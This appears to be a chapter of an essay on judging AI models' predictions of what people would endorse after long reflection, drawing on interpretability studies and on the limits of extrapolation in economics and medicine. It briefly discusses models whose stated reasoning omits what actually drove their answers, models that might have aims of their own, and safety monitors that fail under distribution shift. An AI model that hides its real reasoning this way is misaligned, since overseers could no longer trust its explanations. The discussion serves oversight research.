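The test has a great advantage over the edited fact sheets because it doesn't need real people. It checks the prediction against the model's own stated reasoning, so researchers can run it for ten years of reflection, or even unlimited reflection, as easily as for a weekend. For the same reason, it can't show that the prediction is right. Real people might care a great deal about who pays for the laboratory, in which case a model that ignores the funding, as its stated reasoning says it does, would pass the test and still predict wrongly.

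### Examining reasons when nobody can check the outcome

Most research on models' moral judgment still focuses on conclusions. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 evaluations by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, found that researchers tested models' verdicts in all but one and asked for a justification in 33. They compared the models' judgments with a reference answer in 52, but asked whether a verdict was reasonable in only 10. Snoswell and colleagues want evaluators to give more weight to the quality of the reasoning, partly because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there may be no correct verdict to compare with. Someone assessing a ten-year prediction has nothing to compare it with either.

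*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* shows how an assessor might evaluate a model's stated reasoning without an answer key. A judge model identifies the type of argument and asks the model under test the standard critical questions for that type. Two judge models then score whether the claims are reasonable to believe, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Across nine models and 200 dilemmas, 18.2% of the scored defenses failed on at least one point. The models usually failed by weakening a claim when questioned, and seldom by contradicting themselves.

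The official could question the pig prediction in the same way. She could ask the model why it predicted two-thirds, and what would change if the tissue could replace kidneys but not hearts. If the model has no good answer, she has reason to doubt the prediction without waiting until 2036.

Faithful reasoning also lets an assessor break a prediction that nobody can check into smaller claims, some of which she can check. She can survey people to find out whether 90 of them accept the experiments for the patients' sake, then give those who do a fact sheet saying that the tissue works and count how many change their minds. If only a tenth do, the prediction of 60 is doubtful. This is the best argument for relying on stated reasons, because she can't break down a bare number, however good the model's record. But if the reasoning isn't faithful, she would be checking claims that the prediction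 never depended on.

The main objection is that today's readers judge those reasons by today's standards. In the argumentation study, for example, two 2026 models decided what was "reasonable to believe", and people settled their disagreements. Like the Americans of 1800, today's readers might reject an accurate forecast. They may more often accept a wrong one because its reasons appeal to them. The same study cites evidence that current models already out-argue expert debaters.

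The objection applies to some checks much more than to others. Ten years of study won't change the fact that two-thirds of 90 is 60, or that a prediction that contradicts itself is a bad one. A reader can also check whether the model's number changes when the tissue fails without relying on anyone's moral outlook. But judging whether two-thirds of the 90 would change their minds over ten years, and whether nothing else would change anyone's, depends on a present-day sense of what moves people.

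## Inspecting the network's internals

The planted hints showed that a model's stated reasoning can leave out something that changed its prediction. The network computes that prediction by doing arithmetic with its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has the weights can follow every step. But nobody designed the steps, so researchers have to work out what each one does. They have managed this for a few very small networks, in one case well enough to explain why the network correctly answers thousands of sums that weren't in its training data.

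### Adding by turning

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113, or 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do such sums. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all of the test pairs right too.

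Inside, the network turns each number into an angle. In one part of the calculation, each step from a number to the next is a turn of 14/113 of a circle, or about 44.6 degrees. Fifty steps make six full turns plus 70.1 degrees, and 80 steps make nine full turns plus 328.1 degrees. The network represents these angles by their sines and cosines, which it combines using the addition formulas from school trigonometry:

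cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 50 and 80, the first formula gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528), or about 0.79, and the second gives about 0.62. Those are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees. Seventeen steps of 44.6 degrees make two full turns plus 38.2 degrees, so 17 has the same angle as the sum.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle for the sum. The answer 17 scores 1, but 25 scores 0.998, because eight more steps make almost one full turn. The network avoids this near tie by repeating the calculation with four other step sizes (35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn) and adding the scores. With steps of 35/113, for example, 17 and 25 are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so 25 scores −0.99. If all five step sizes count equally, 17 gets a total of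 5 and 25 only about 1.4.

The addition formulas hold for any two angles. So if the network gives each of the 113 numbers its proper angle and combines the angles by the formulas, it will get all 12,769 pairs right, including the about 8,900 outside the training data. Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's scores. Its error rose sharply when they deleted any one of the five step sizes, and fell when they deleted everything except those five.

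Early in training, the network had memorized the training pairs, so its record on them was already as good as it would be at the end. The researchers could tell memorizing from calculating by deleting all five step sizes and retesting the network on the training pairs. The deletion did little harm at first, but it did more and more between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. The mechanism was changing during that period, even though the network's scores without the deletion hardly changed on either the training pairs or the others. However, the researchers could run this test only because they already knew from the finished network which step sizes to delete.

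Their account also doesn't explain how one of the network's layers produces the combinations that the formulas require, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out. This gap hardly matters for sums, because anyone can run the network on all 12,769 pairs and check its answers. It would matter more if most cases were impossible to check.

An explanation of one network may not apply to another with the same track record. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to do the same sums in a qualitatively different way. The mechanism does sometimes recur. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a network that gives its answers as images. But an assessor can't assume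 that an explanation of a model still holds after further training.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

A good enough explanation of a network should let us prove how accurate it is without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on a different task, picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 small networks and found that all of them worked in much the same way. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention (weight in the calculation) as a number that is smaller by one, then copies the number that gets the most. Given 12, 40, 41 and 7, a network puts about 77% of its attention on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40, so it answers 41.

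There are 16.8 million possible sequences of four numbers. Running a network on all of them takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. A proof that treats the network as three separate pathways takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average. A proof that relies on the full explanation takes about 2 million but guarantees only 70%.

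The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst way. In one attempt, the assumed errors grew orders of magnitude larger than the real ones, which made the guarantee worthless. A weak guarantee is still informative, since Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents such proofs as a way to grade explanations reached by other methods.

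These results depended on conditions that don't hold for endorsement predictions. The networks were tiny, the researchers could list every possible input, and a simple rule gave the right answer for each one. Nobody can list every description of a city and its people, and no rule gives the number who would accept experiments on pigs after ten years of study. At most, a proof could establish what a model computes, such as a growing weight for animal pain, but not whether its predictions about people are right.

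### Accurate orbits without gravity

A predictor can also be extremely accurate without using the law that produced its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would go next. In solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The simulation moved the planets by Newton's laws, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

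If the model had learned Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to predict forces, because masses and distances determine them. The researchers trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces in 10,000 solar systems, took five random samples of systems, and had a program search for the formula that best fit the model's predictions in each sample. The program found five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three didn't involve distance. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

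The five formulas may reveal little about what the model computes, since a program that searches for formulas will find one for almost any set of bad predictions. But the model clearly failed, and the researchers detected this without looking inside the network. A similar test would suit an endorsement predictor. If a model predicts the outcome of weekend discussions by keeping track of people's reasons, a few dozen examples should be enough to teach it to predict which reason each participant will give up. If it needs thousands, it probably predicts the outcome some other way.

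Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the cause to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the training. They had divided space into 7,000 bins along each axis and given the network no information about which bins were neighbors. Liu and colleagues used exact positions instead and varied how much of a planet's past path the network could use. When the network had 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's account of the planets, but the force only roughly. When it had only the two latest positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse only roughly.

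The network that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, because it was less sensitive to small errors in the positions. Anyone who chose between the two networks by track record would have chosen the one without the law. That isn't necessarily a mistake. Any planet that orbits a lone sun follows an ellipse, so fitting ellipses works even for orbits the network has never seen. The method would fail if a passing star pulled the planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network with the law could cope with such a radical change, though they didn't test this.

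So knowing how a model makes its predictions helps even when its method is wrong, because we can then tell where the predictions will stop working, as we could with the toy program that followed the graduates' views.

### Tracing a language model

Current language models are too large to take apart by hand, but researchers can trace parts of their calculations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One route estimates the rough size of the sum, while a parallel route works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A reader who believed that description might expect the model to add very long numbers just as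 reliably, but the traced routes give no reason to expect this.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method. The units in a language model are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a more readable stand-in for much of the network. It is made of units called features, many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas. The stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the model's next word. They then drop the minor contributions and draw the rest as a graph.

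The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by intervening in the original model. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph suggests that it identifies Texas first. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", as expected if it looks up the capital of whichever state's features are active.

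The researchers also found a shortcut alongside the two steps. An endorsement predictor could similarly combine reasons with surface cues. An investigator would need to find out how much each contributes, and whether the balance changes when the question is about ten years of reflection instead of a weekend.

The method explains only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. On prompts that left out the easiest words, the best stand-in for a smaller research model chose the same next word as the original half the time. The graphs also show what information the model moved from one word to another, but not why. This would be a serious gap in the pig example, where an investigator may want to know why the model attended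 to the animal charity that funded the survey and not to the tissue.

These figures are from 2025, and the methods may have improved. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs. Anthropic also released tools for applying the method to models whose weights are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). For a model whose weights are private, a city official would still have to rely on the company or on someone it gives access to.

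### What to look for behind the number 60

Nobody appears to have published a trace of an endorsement prediction, but the work on Dallas suggests how to make one. In the earlier example, the model predicts that only 60 of the 200 people will still accept the experiments after ten years, because laboratory-grown tissue works. If the model bases this number on people's reasons, the graph should contain features for the patients' need and for a replacement that works, and both should affect the number. If it relies on what people commonly approve of, the main path to the number should start from features for majority or educated opinion. The path could also start from the model's own default view of animal experiments.

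Finding a feature for pain or for patients would prove little, because the prompt mentions both and almost any model would represent them while reading it. Vafa and colleagues make a related point about probes, simple programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. A probe may be able to read many different things there, but it can't show which of them the network uses. The investigator therefore has to intervene. She could replace the features for tissue that works with features for tissue that fails, taken from another prompt, as the researchers did with California and Texas. The prediction should then rise from 60 to about 120. If she suppresses the features for popular opinion instead, it should stay fairly close to 60.

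The prediction need not stay at exactly 60. It starts from the 120 people who accept the experiments now, so a good predictor has to represent current opinion somewhere. The investigator should worry if only current opinion affects the number, or if suppressing it has the same effect on the weekend and ten-year predictions, since people's present views should matter less after ten years.

Comparing those two predictions would be most useful. If the same features affect both, in roughly the way that people's reasons would, the model's record on weekend predictions gives some support to its ten-year prediction. If the weekend prediction comes from people's reasons but the ten-year one comes from the model's own view, as the results from simulated voters suggest could happen, even a very good record on weekend predictions doesn't support the ten-year one.

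An investigator would have to make many graphs, because each graph explains one word of the output and a current model usually writes out its reasoning before it gives a number. A graph for "60" might lead back to the model's sentence about two-thirds of 90 people. She would then need another graph to find out where "two-thirds" came from, and a third if that led back to an earlier sentence.

Training a probe to recognize when a model is relying on popular opinion would take fewer resources. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* notes that researchers have already found internal representations of whether a statement is true. It suggests studying models' internals partly to learn whether they reach their outputs "for the right reason", and partly to predict their behavior in unfamiliar situations. It adds that a model can't easily control its internal activity,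 which is an advantage over stated reasoning if the model might have aims of its own.

But a probe is also a predictor with a track record. If researchers train it on weekend cases, it may fail on questions about ten years. Anthropic warns of a substantial risk that such monitors fail under distribution shift. An investigator could reduce this risk by checking the probe against interventions on the ten-year question.

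### Explanations that fit and still mislead

An explanation of a network, like the network's predictions, can be right about familiar cases and wrong about new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman et al., 2023) found that simplified accounts of a model can match it closely on familiar data and then depart from it on new data. Suppose an investigator wants to understand the pig predictor's ten-year prediction. She concludes that the model counts the people who lose their reason for accepting the experiments and predicts that two-thirds of them will change their minds. Her account matches the model on all 200 checked cases. But the model also raises the weight of animal pain by 10% a year, which makes no visible difference over a weekend, so her account is wrong about the ten-year prediction.

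For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections that make the stand-in's output match the original's exactly, but they warn that the two may still work differently. They compare the stand-in to an approximation that agrees with a curve near one point and departs from it further away. An exact match on a weekend prompt is therefore no evidence about a ten-year prompt.

Those who favor studying the mechanism can reasonably reply that testing the investigator's account, like testing stated reasoning, doesn't require real people. She could use the account to forecast the model's answers for one, five, ten and fifty years, then compare those forecasts with the answers the model gives. In this example, the fault would probably show up by the five-year comparison. She can also test whether her account correctly forecasts the effect of each intervention at each length of time.

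Another difficulty is that several explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that incompatible explanations can fit even a single small network. The same will probably happen with a language model, so an investigator who finds one explanation that works can't assume it's the only one.

Whether this matters depends on how the explanations differ. If two accounts place the step about patients' needs in different layers of the network but match on every prediction and every intervention that affects reasons, an assessor can use either. But if one account implies that the ten-year prediction depends on the model's own opinion and the other implies that it doesn't, she needs to know which is right. She can look for an intervention that would have different results under the two accounts. She may not find one, perhaps because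 the tools can't yet isolate the relevant features, and then she should treat the question as open rather than choose the explanation she found first.

Investigators can also miss a simple explanation. Several studies had concluded that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime use a messier method than those trained to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the apparent messiness came from analyzing multiplication with a mathematical tool suited to addition. When analyzed with a tool suited to multiplication, the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁵. This equals 5, which is also the remainder when 2 × 6 is divided by 7.

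The researchers knew where to look because mathematicians had long ago worked out the theory of such numbers. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people's reasons change over ten years. The method requires knowing what to look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge about their own probes. A language model might represent something about moral reflection that has no ordinary name, and an investigator who searched only for "pain", "patients" and "popular opinion" would miss it. A failed search is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no systematic way of making its prediction.

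### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Even when investigators find the right information in a network, the network may not use it. Konrad and colleagues cite a study by Basu and colleagues of a model in a clinical setting. The researchers could detect hazards from the model's internal activity more reliably than its answers reflected them, with a gap of 53 percentage points.

This is a problem for anyone trying to certify a prediction by finding the right considerations inside the model. The pig predictor might represent that the tissue works, how many people accept the experiments for the patients' sake, and even the connection between the two, but still output a number that depends on none of them.

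Looking inside the model can still be useful despite this gap. The answers alone show that the model omitted hazards, but not whether it represented them internally. That distinction affects what to do next. The pig predictor may need better information if it never represents the connection between the tissue and the patients, but more information probably won't help if it represents the connection and doesn't use it. The gap is also a reason to put more weight on interventions than on probes, because an intervention tests whether the information affects the answer.

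Investigators who find a fault may not be able to fix it by editing the network's internals. Konrad and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that changing the prompt or training the model further steered its behavior better than adjusting features did. A developer who learns that the pig predictor ignores the tissue would therefore probably retrain the predictor. Retraining changes the weights, so the investigators would have to repeat the interventions on the new version before relying on its ten-year prediction.

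## Asking whether the mechanism still applies in deep reflection

Suppose the investigators repeat their interventions on the retrained predictor, and this time the results show that it works from people's reasons, whether it is predicting their views after a weekend of reflection or after ten years. Its own view of animal experiments no longer affects the number. The investigators now know how the model gets to 60, but not whether the two hundred people would get there. That depends on how people change their minds over ten years, a separate mechanism that isn't in the network.

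### One network in two cities

Suppose surveys give identical results in two cities today, but in one, people who study experiments on pigs care more about the animals' pain every year, while in the other their concern stays the same. If investigators give the same model the same description of the residents in both cities, they will get the same graphs, intervention results and prediction. But the residents end up with different views, so the prediction is wrong in at least one city, and the investigators can't find out which by examining the network.

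The network that adds modulo 113 relies on the addition formulas, which hold for all angles, so nobody had to ask whether its mechanism would still apply. We have to ask this about a model's predictions of what people would value after ten years of study, because there is no comparable theorem about how people respond to it.

A network may still contain some information about people, because language models learn from text that includes the memoirs of people who changed their minds over decades. If the predictor turned out to increase the weight it gives animal pain by 10% for each year of reflection, it might have picked up a real pattern that psychologists have missed, and someone should test it. But it might only have learned how stories of moral growth usually go, since people who study a question for ten years without changing their minds rarely write memoirs about it.

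### The argument in six premises

Someone who trusts the ten-year prediction because of how the model works needs an argument like this:

1. In the checked cases, the model's predictions came close to what people went on to say.
2. The model made those predictions by working out people's reasons, how much weight each reason carries and which reasons new facts remove.
3. It makes its ten-year prediction in the same way.
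4. In the checked cases, people's answers really do depend on their reasons in roughly the way the model computes.
5. What decides people's answers after a fact sheet or a weekend still decides them after ten years of study. (*This is the transfer assumption.*)
6. Ten years of study, as specified, would lead the two hundred to one result, or at least to a definite range of results with definite odds.

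The conclusion is that the ten-year prediction is probably close to what the two hundred would endorse.

A track record, tests of stated reasoning and interventions on the network can support the claims about the model. Experiments with fact sheets can show that, in the short run, people's answers depend on their reasons. None of this supports the transfer assumption or the claim that there is a definite result, because both are about years of reflection that nobody has observed.

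Someone who judges the model only by its track record must also assume that whatever the model is doing will carry over to deep reflection, and this is harder to test because she doesn't know what the model is doing. Someone who knows the mechanism can state exactly what has to carry over and look for evidence about each part.

The assumption allows people to change in some ways. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes a formal method for working out which differences matter. Researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every place where the people they studied might differ from the people they want to know about.

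For example, researchers tell a random half of the two hundred people that laboratory-grown tissue works. In that half, 30% accept the experiments, compared with 60% of the rest, so 45% accept them overall. If the only difference after ten years is that everyone knows about the tissue, the researchers can use the 30% figure and predict that 60 of the two hundred will accept the experiments. The mark is on how many people know, which the researchers can correct for. But if ten years of study also changes how people respond to the knowledge, the 30% figure no longer applies, and the researchers can't correct the prediction by recalculating from the same data.

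According to the same paper, people often skip this step and assume for convenience that a result will hold elsewhere. The method also can't supply the marks showing where the two groups may differ, and *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) assumes that the analyst already knows this, at least roughly. The method mainly helps her learn what she has to assume.

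That knowledge is easy to lack. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) gives an example. A nutrition program in Tamil Nadu, India, cut severe malnutrition among children aged 6 to 24 months by at least a third, but a similar program in Bangladesh achieved little. The children's bodies presumably worked the same way in both places, but in Bangladesh the food often went to other family members. The program had trained mothers, but men did the shopping and mothers-in-law ran many of the households.

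### Rats, mice and people

In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel named the underlying difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that scientists study a stand-in, such as rats, because they can't study the target directly. But to know that the stand-in is suitable, they seem to need knowledge of the target that would make the stand-in unnecessary. In the pig example, the people after a weekend are the stand-in, and the same people after ten years are the target.

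Steel answers that scientists can first work out the mechanism in the stand-in, step by step, and then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that matters. Late stages are especially useful to compare, because an early difference matters only if it leads to a later one.

His example is aflatoxins, poisons that some molds produce on crops. They cause cancer in rats, but studies hadn't found this in mice. People who had eaten more aflatoxins got cancer more often, but something else might have caused the cancer, and nobody could ethically feed aflatoxins to volunteers to find out. Scientists therefore wanted to know whether people respond to aflatoxins more like rats or mice.

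The body processes the poison in two phases. The first is similar in mice, rats and people. In the second, mice neutralize the poison very effectively, but rats and people don't. The remaining poison binds to DNA in rats' liver cells, which then show an unusual number of mutations of one particular kind. Human cells in a dish develop the same kind. Rats are therefore a better guide to people than mice are. Someone who had compared only the first phase would have had no reason to reject mice as a guide.

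Researchers can use the same approach to decide where to look in the pig example. A person takes in facts, sees which of her reasons they affect, weighs the reasons she has left, and answers. Ten years of study will give her more facts, but it probably won't change how she takes them in. It is much more likely to change how she weighs her reasons, so researchers should compare that stage. They could ask newcomers to committees that approve animal experiments, and members who have served for ten years, how much animal pain they would accept for a given benefit to patients. Long-serving members chose to stay, so this evidence would have the same weakness as the figures on people who had eaten aflatoxins.

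Howick and colleagues object that Steel hasn't escaped the circle. Scientists learned that people resemble rats by studying people and human samples, so Howick and colleagues consider the rats redundant. This seems too strong, because cells in a dish can't show the whole course from poison to tumor. The rats showed that course, and the cells showed that people share a crucial part of it. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* is also more favorable to such comparisons. Drawing on the development of statins, it argues that extrapolation becomes more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar.

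The objection is stronger for deep idealization. The toxicologists had human cells and data on exposed people. Someone assessing the ten-year prediction has at best the committee members and some year-long studies. For unlimited reflection, she has no counterpart to the human cells, because nobody has ever reached a late stage of it.

### People who adjust to the change

Unlike livers, people can change how they decide in response to the thing whose effect researchers want to predict. The economist Robert Lucas used this point against the leading economic models of his day in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The models forecast the next few months well, so economists also used them to estimate the effects of policies that no government had tried. In past data, unemployment was low when inflation was high. The models therefore implied that a government could keep unemployment down by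 accepting permanent inflation. But once people expect inflation, they build it into their wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

Lucas wrote such models in the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the government's policy, ε is chance, and θ is a set of fixed numbers describing how people respond, such as how much of an extra dollar they spend. Economists can estimate θ quite well while policy goes on as before. A new policy changes what people expect, which changes how they respond, so θ changes as well. Lucas stressed that he wasn't accusing economists of estimating θ badly. Even the true value before the change would be the wrong one afterwards.

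He also explained why the short-term forecasts were so good. Forecasters kept refitting their equations, corrected for their recent errors and largely ignored data from before 1947. That works well if θ drifts slowly, but forecasts that are nearly right for the next quarter can then be wrong by any amount in the long run.

The pig example shows how fast drift can add up. Suppose the number of people who accept the experiments moves up or down at random by one person a week. A prediction that ignores this will be off by one person after a week. After ten years it will typically be off by about 23 people (the square root of 520 weeks), not 520, because random steps partly cancel out. If the number instead drifts steadily in one direction, even a tenth of a person a week adds up to 52 people over the same ten years.

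Reading a fact sheet leaves θ mostly unchanged, since people respond to it as they are. Ten years of study is more like a new policy, because it is partly practice in weighing reasons and so could change how people respond. Such a change might also explain the reversal that GPT-4o missed in the 2024 survey.

Steel discusses a case in which the change was delayed. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first even the poorest villagers, who worked for wages, were better off. Then landowners found that with so little time between crops, renting harvesting machines was cheaper than hiring laborers. Wages declined, and so did the feasts and bonuses that landowners had used to keep workers loyal. An evaluator who reported early would have described the project's effects correctly but given the village bad advice.

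The usual remedy for Lucas's problem is to build models from people's aims and the way they form expectations, which should stay the same when policy changes. Those who want to know a model's mechanism have a similar hope. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested the remedy on American data from 1966 to 1997, during which the central bank changed its policy. They found that some models built this way may have been less stable than simple ones that extrapolate from past values. The simple versions of two standard equations explained 81% and 90% of the variation, while the deeper versions explained practically none, though the comparison isn't quite like for like.

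A model that describes the wrong mechanism can do worse than one that describes no mechanism. Estrella and Fuhrer add that even a model that has stayed stable through every past change might not remain stable under a new kind of change.

### The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats, which doctors regarded as a warning of sudden death. Certain drugs suppress these beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by giving patients either a drug or a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed.

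The organizers stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group, and the investigators couldn't explain why.

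The doctors were right that the drugs suppressed extra beats. They had confirmed one path from the drugs to the patient's survival, but the drugs also affected survival through another path that nobody had suspected. Howick and colleagues use this example to argue against Steel, because comparing a late stage of the mechanism is enough only if every important influence passes through that stage.

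The same thing could happen with the pigs. Suppose the model is right that 60 of the 90 people who accept the experiments for the patients' sake change their minds when the tissue works. But during the ten years, the 200 people also visit the laboratory every month and come to trust its staff, and 30 of the 80 original objectors drop their objections. Then 90 people accept the experiments, not the 60 the model predicted. The prediction is off by 30 even though every step the investigators found in the model matches something real in people.

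Knowledge of a mechanism may therefore be more useful for casting doubt on an extrapolation than for justifying one. Howick and colleagues describe an arthritis drug, benoxaprofen, that worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed a number of elderly patients. Doctors could have predicted this, because the liver breaks the drug down and frail old people have weaker livers. One known relevant difference is enough to make an extrapolation doubtful, but justifying one requires showing that no such difference exists or correcting for those that do. The CAST researchers could discover the mistake because they had a placebo group and a count of deaths, but nobody will ever have either for a prediction about unlimited reflection.

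### Why new values may follow from old ones

None of these cases shows that the transfer assumption is false. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) makes the best argument for it. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He needs no data on how the cousin has reacted to scorpions, because he can infer the preference from what he knows about scorpions and the assumption that the cousin values his health. People can likewise predict that others would want to avoid a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, even though statistical methods have no past cases to learn from.

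This works because people value many things as means to others. Somebody wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for the value V of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is o's intrinsic value to the person. The impact of o on another outcome x is how much she thinks o changes the probability of x, multiplied by how much better or worse x is for her than its absence.

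One of the 120 people who accept the experiments gives a cure for a disease a value of 100. She thinks the experiments raise the chance of a cure from 20% to 50%, so their impact on the cure is worth 100 × 0.3, or 30. She gives the pigs' suffering a value of −20, and the experiments make it certain. If nothing else matters to her, the experiments have a total value of 30 − 20, or 10, and she accepts them. Then she learns that laboratory-grown tissue would give the same 50% chance of a cure without pigs. The experiments' impact on the cure falls to 0, their total value falls to −20, and she objects. A model with accurate information about her reasons could have predicted her objection even though she had never mentioned tissue.

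This predictor doesn't extend a trend, so it can handle facts that were absent from every checked case. The transfer assumption is therefore quite plausible if the idealization only supplies facts, even a great many. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help a man smoke if he values smoking only because he falsely believes it is harmless. That question doesn't arise for an endorsement prediction, which is about what the man would endorse if he knew the facts.

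But the formula derives the value of means from the value of ends, and it takes the ends as given. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's observation that a man who says he exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, can give no further reason for hating pain. Deep reflection might change how much such ends matter to someone, and the formula can't be used to predict whether it will. If the woman's concern for the pigs grows by 10% a year, their suffering will matter more to her than the cure in the fifth year, and she will object to the experiments even if the tissue never works.

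Some standards may not come from people's ends. Leibo and colleagues argue that much of what people find appropriate is convention, which is often arbitrary and which people keep up because of precedent and others' approval. No one could work out from a stranger's deeper values how close he likes to stand in conversation. If people accept experiments on pigs partly because everyone around them does, their views could change when other people's do, even if the facts and everyone's reasons stayed the same. The pigs are also a harder case than the scorpion because people's ends conflict over the pigs, whereas health and safety both count against the scorpion.

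### Reflecting as people would

Carlsmith offers a different hope, which also covers changes in ends. Philosophers often propose a general account of a concept such as knowledge or right action, test it on particular cases, and then revise the account or their judgments about the cases until the two fit. Carlsmith sees this as a way to extend concepts to cases unlike any that people have met before. He wants AIs to do this in ways people would endorse on reflection, which he calls human-like philosophy. Such an AI could carry out the reflection itself and revise people's present weights along the way, as people would, rather than just apply those weights to new facts.

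He expects advanced AIs to become capable of this by default, because systems that surpass people at everything will surpass them at this too. He thinks it will be harder to ensure that they actually do philosophy this way. An assessor would also have to show that the particular model she is judging has the ability, and she can compare its reflection with people's only over short stretches.

Small mismatches could add up over longer reflections. If a model has a 99% chance of taking the same step people would, it has a 95% chance of getting through five steps without a mismatch, but only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred. This assumes that nobody corrects a step, but people do correct some when they reflect, because they reconsider judgments that fit badly with their others.

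Carlsmith argues that an AI could still be honest in the cases that matter even if its concept of honesty, and its way of extending that concept, were slightly inhuman. But he thinks the AI has to match humans more closely when the answer depends on subtleties of a concept, and predictions about long reflection often depend on them.

### Where people start and what they hear first

People who keep reflecting in the same way throughout may still reach different conclusions. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from an urn with one red ball and one blue ball, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this. Red balls could represent arguments for the experiments and blue balls arguments against them, with each argument a person studies making her more likely to look for another on the same side.

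After a thousand draws, further draws hardly change the share of red balls. But the share settles somewhere different in each run, and every share is equally likely, so even someone who knew the rule perfectly couldn't predict the result. The starting point also matters, since an urn that begins with ten balls of each color usually ends up between 30% and 70% red.

The urn shows that complete knowledge of a mechanism, even one that never changes, doesn't guarantee a useful prediction. It isn't evidence about people, who may also seek out their opponents' arguments. The early draws matter most in the urn, so researchers could detect this kind of dependence on order by running the same weekend with several groups, but that wouldn't work if the order only began to matter in the fourth year.

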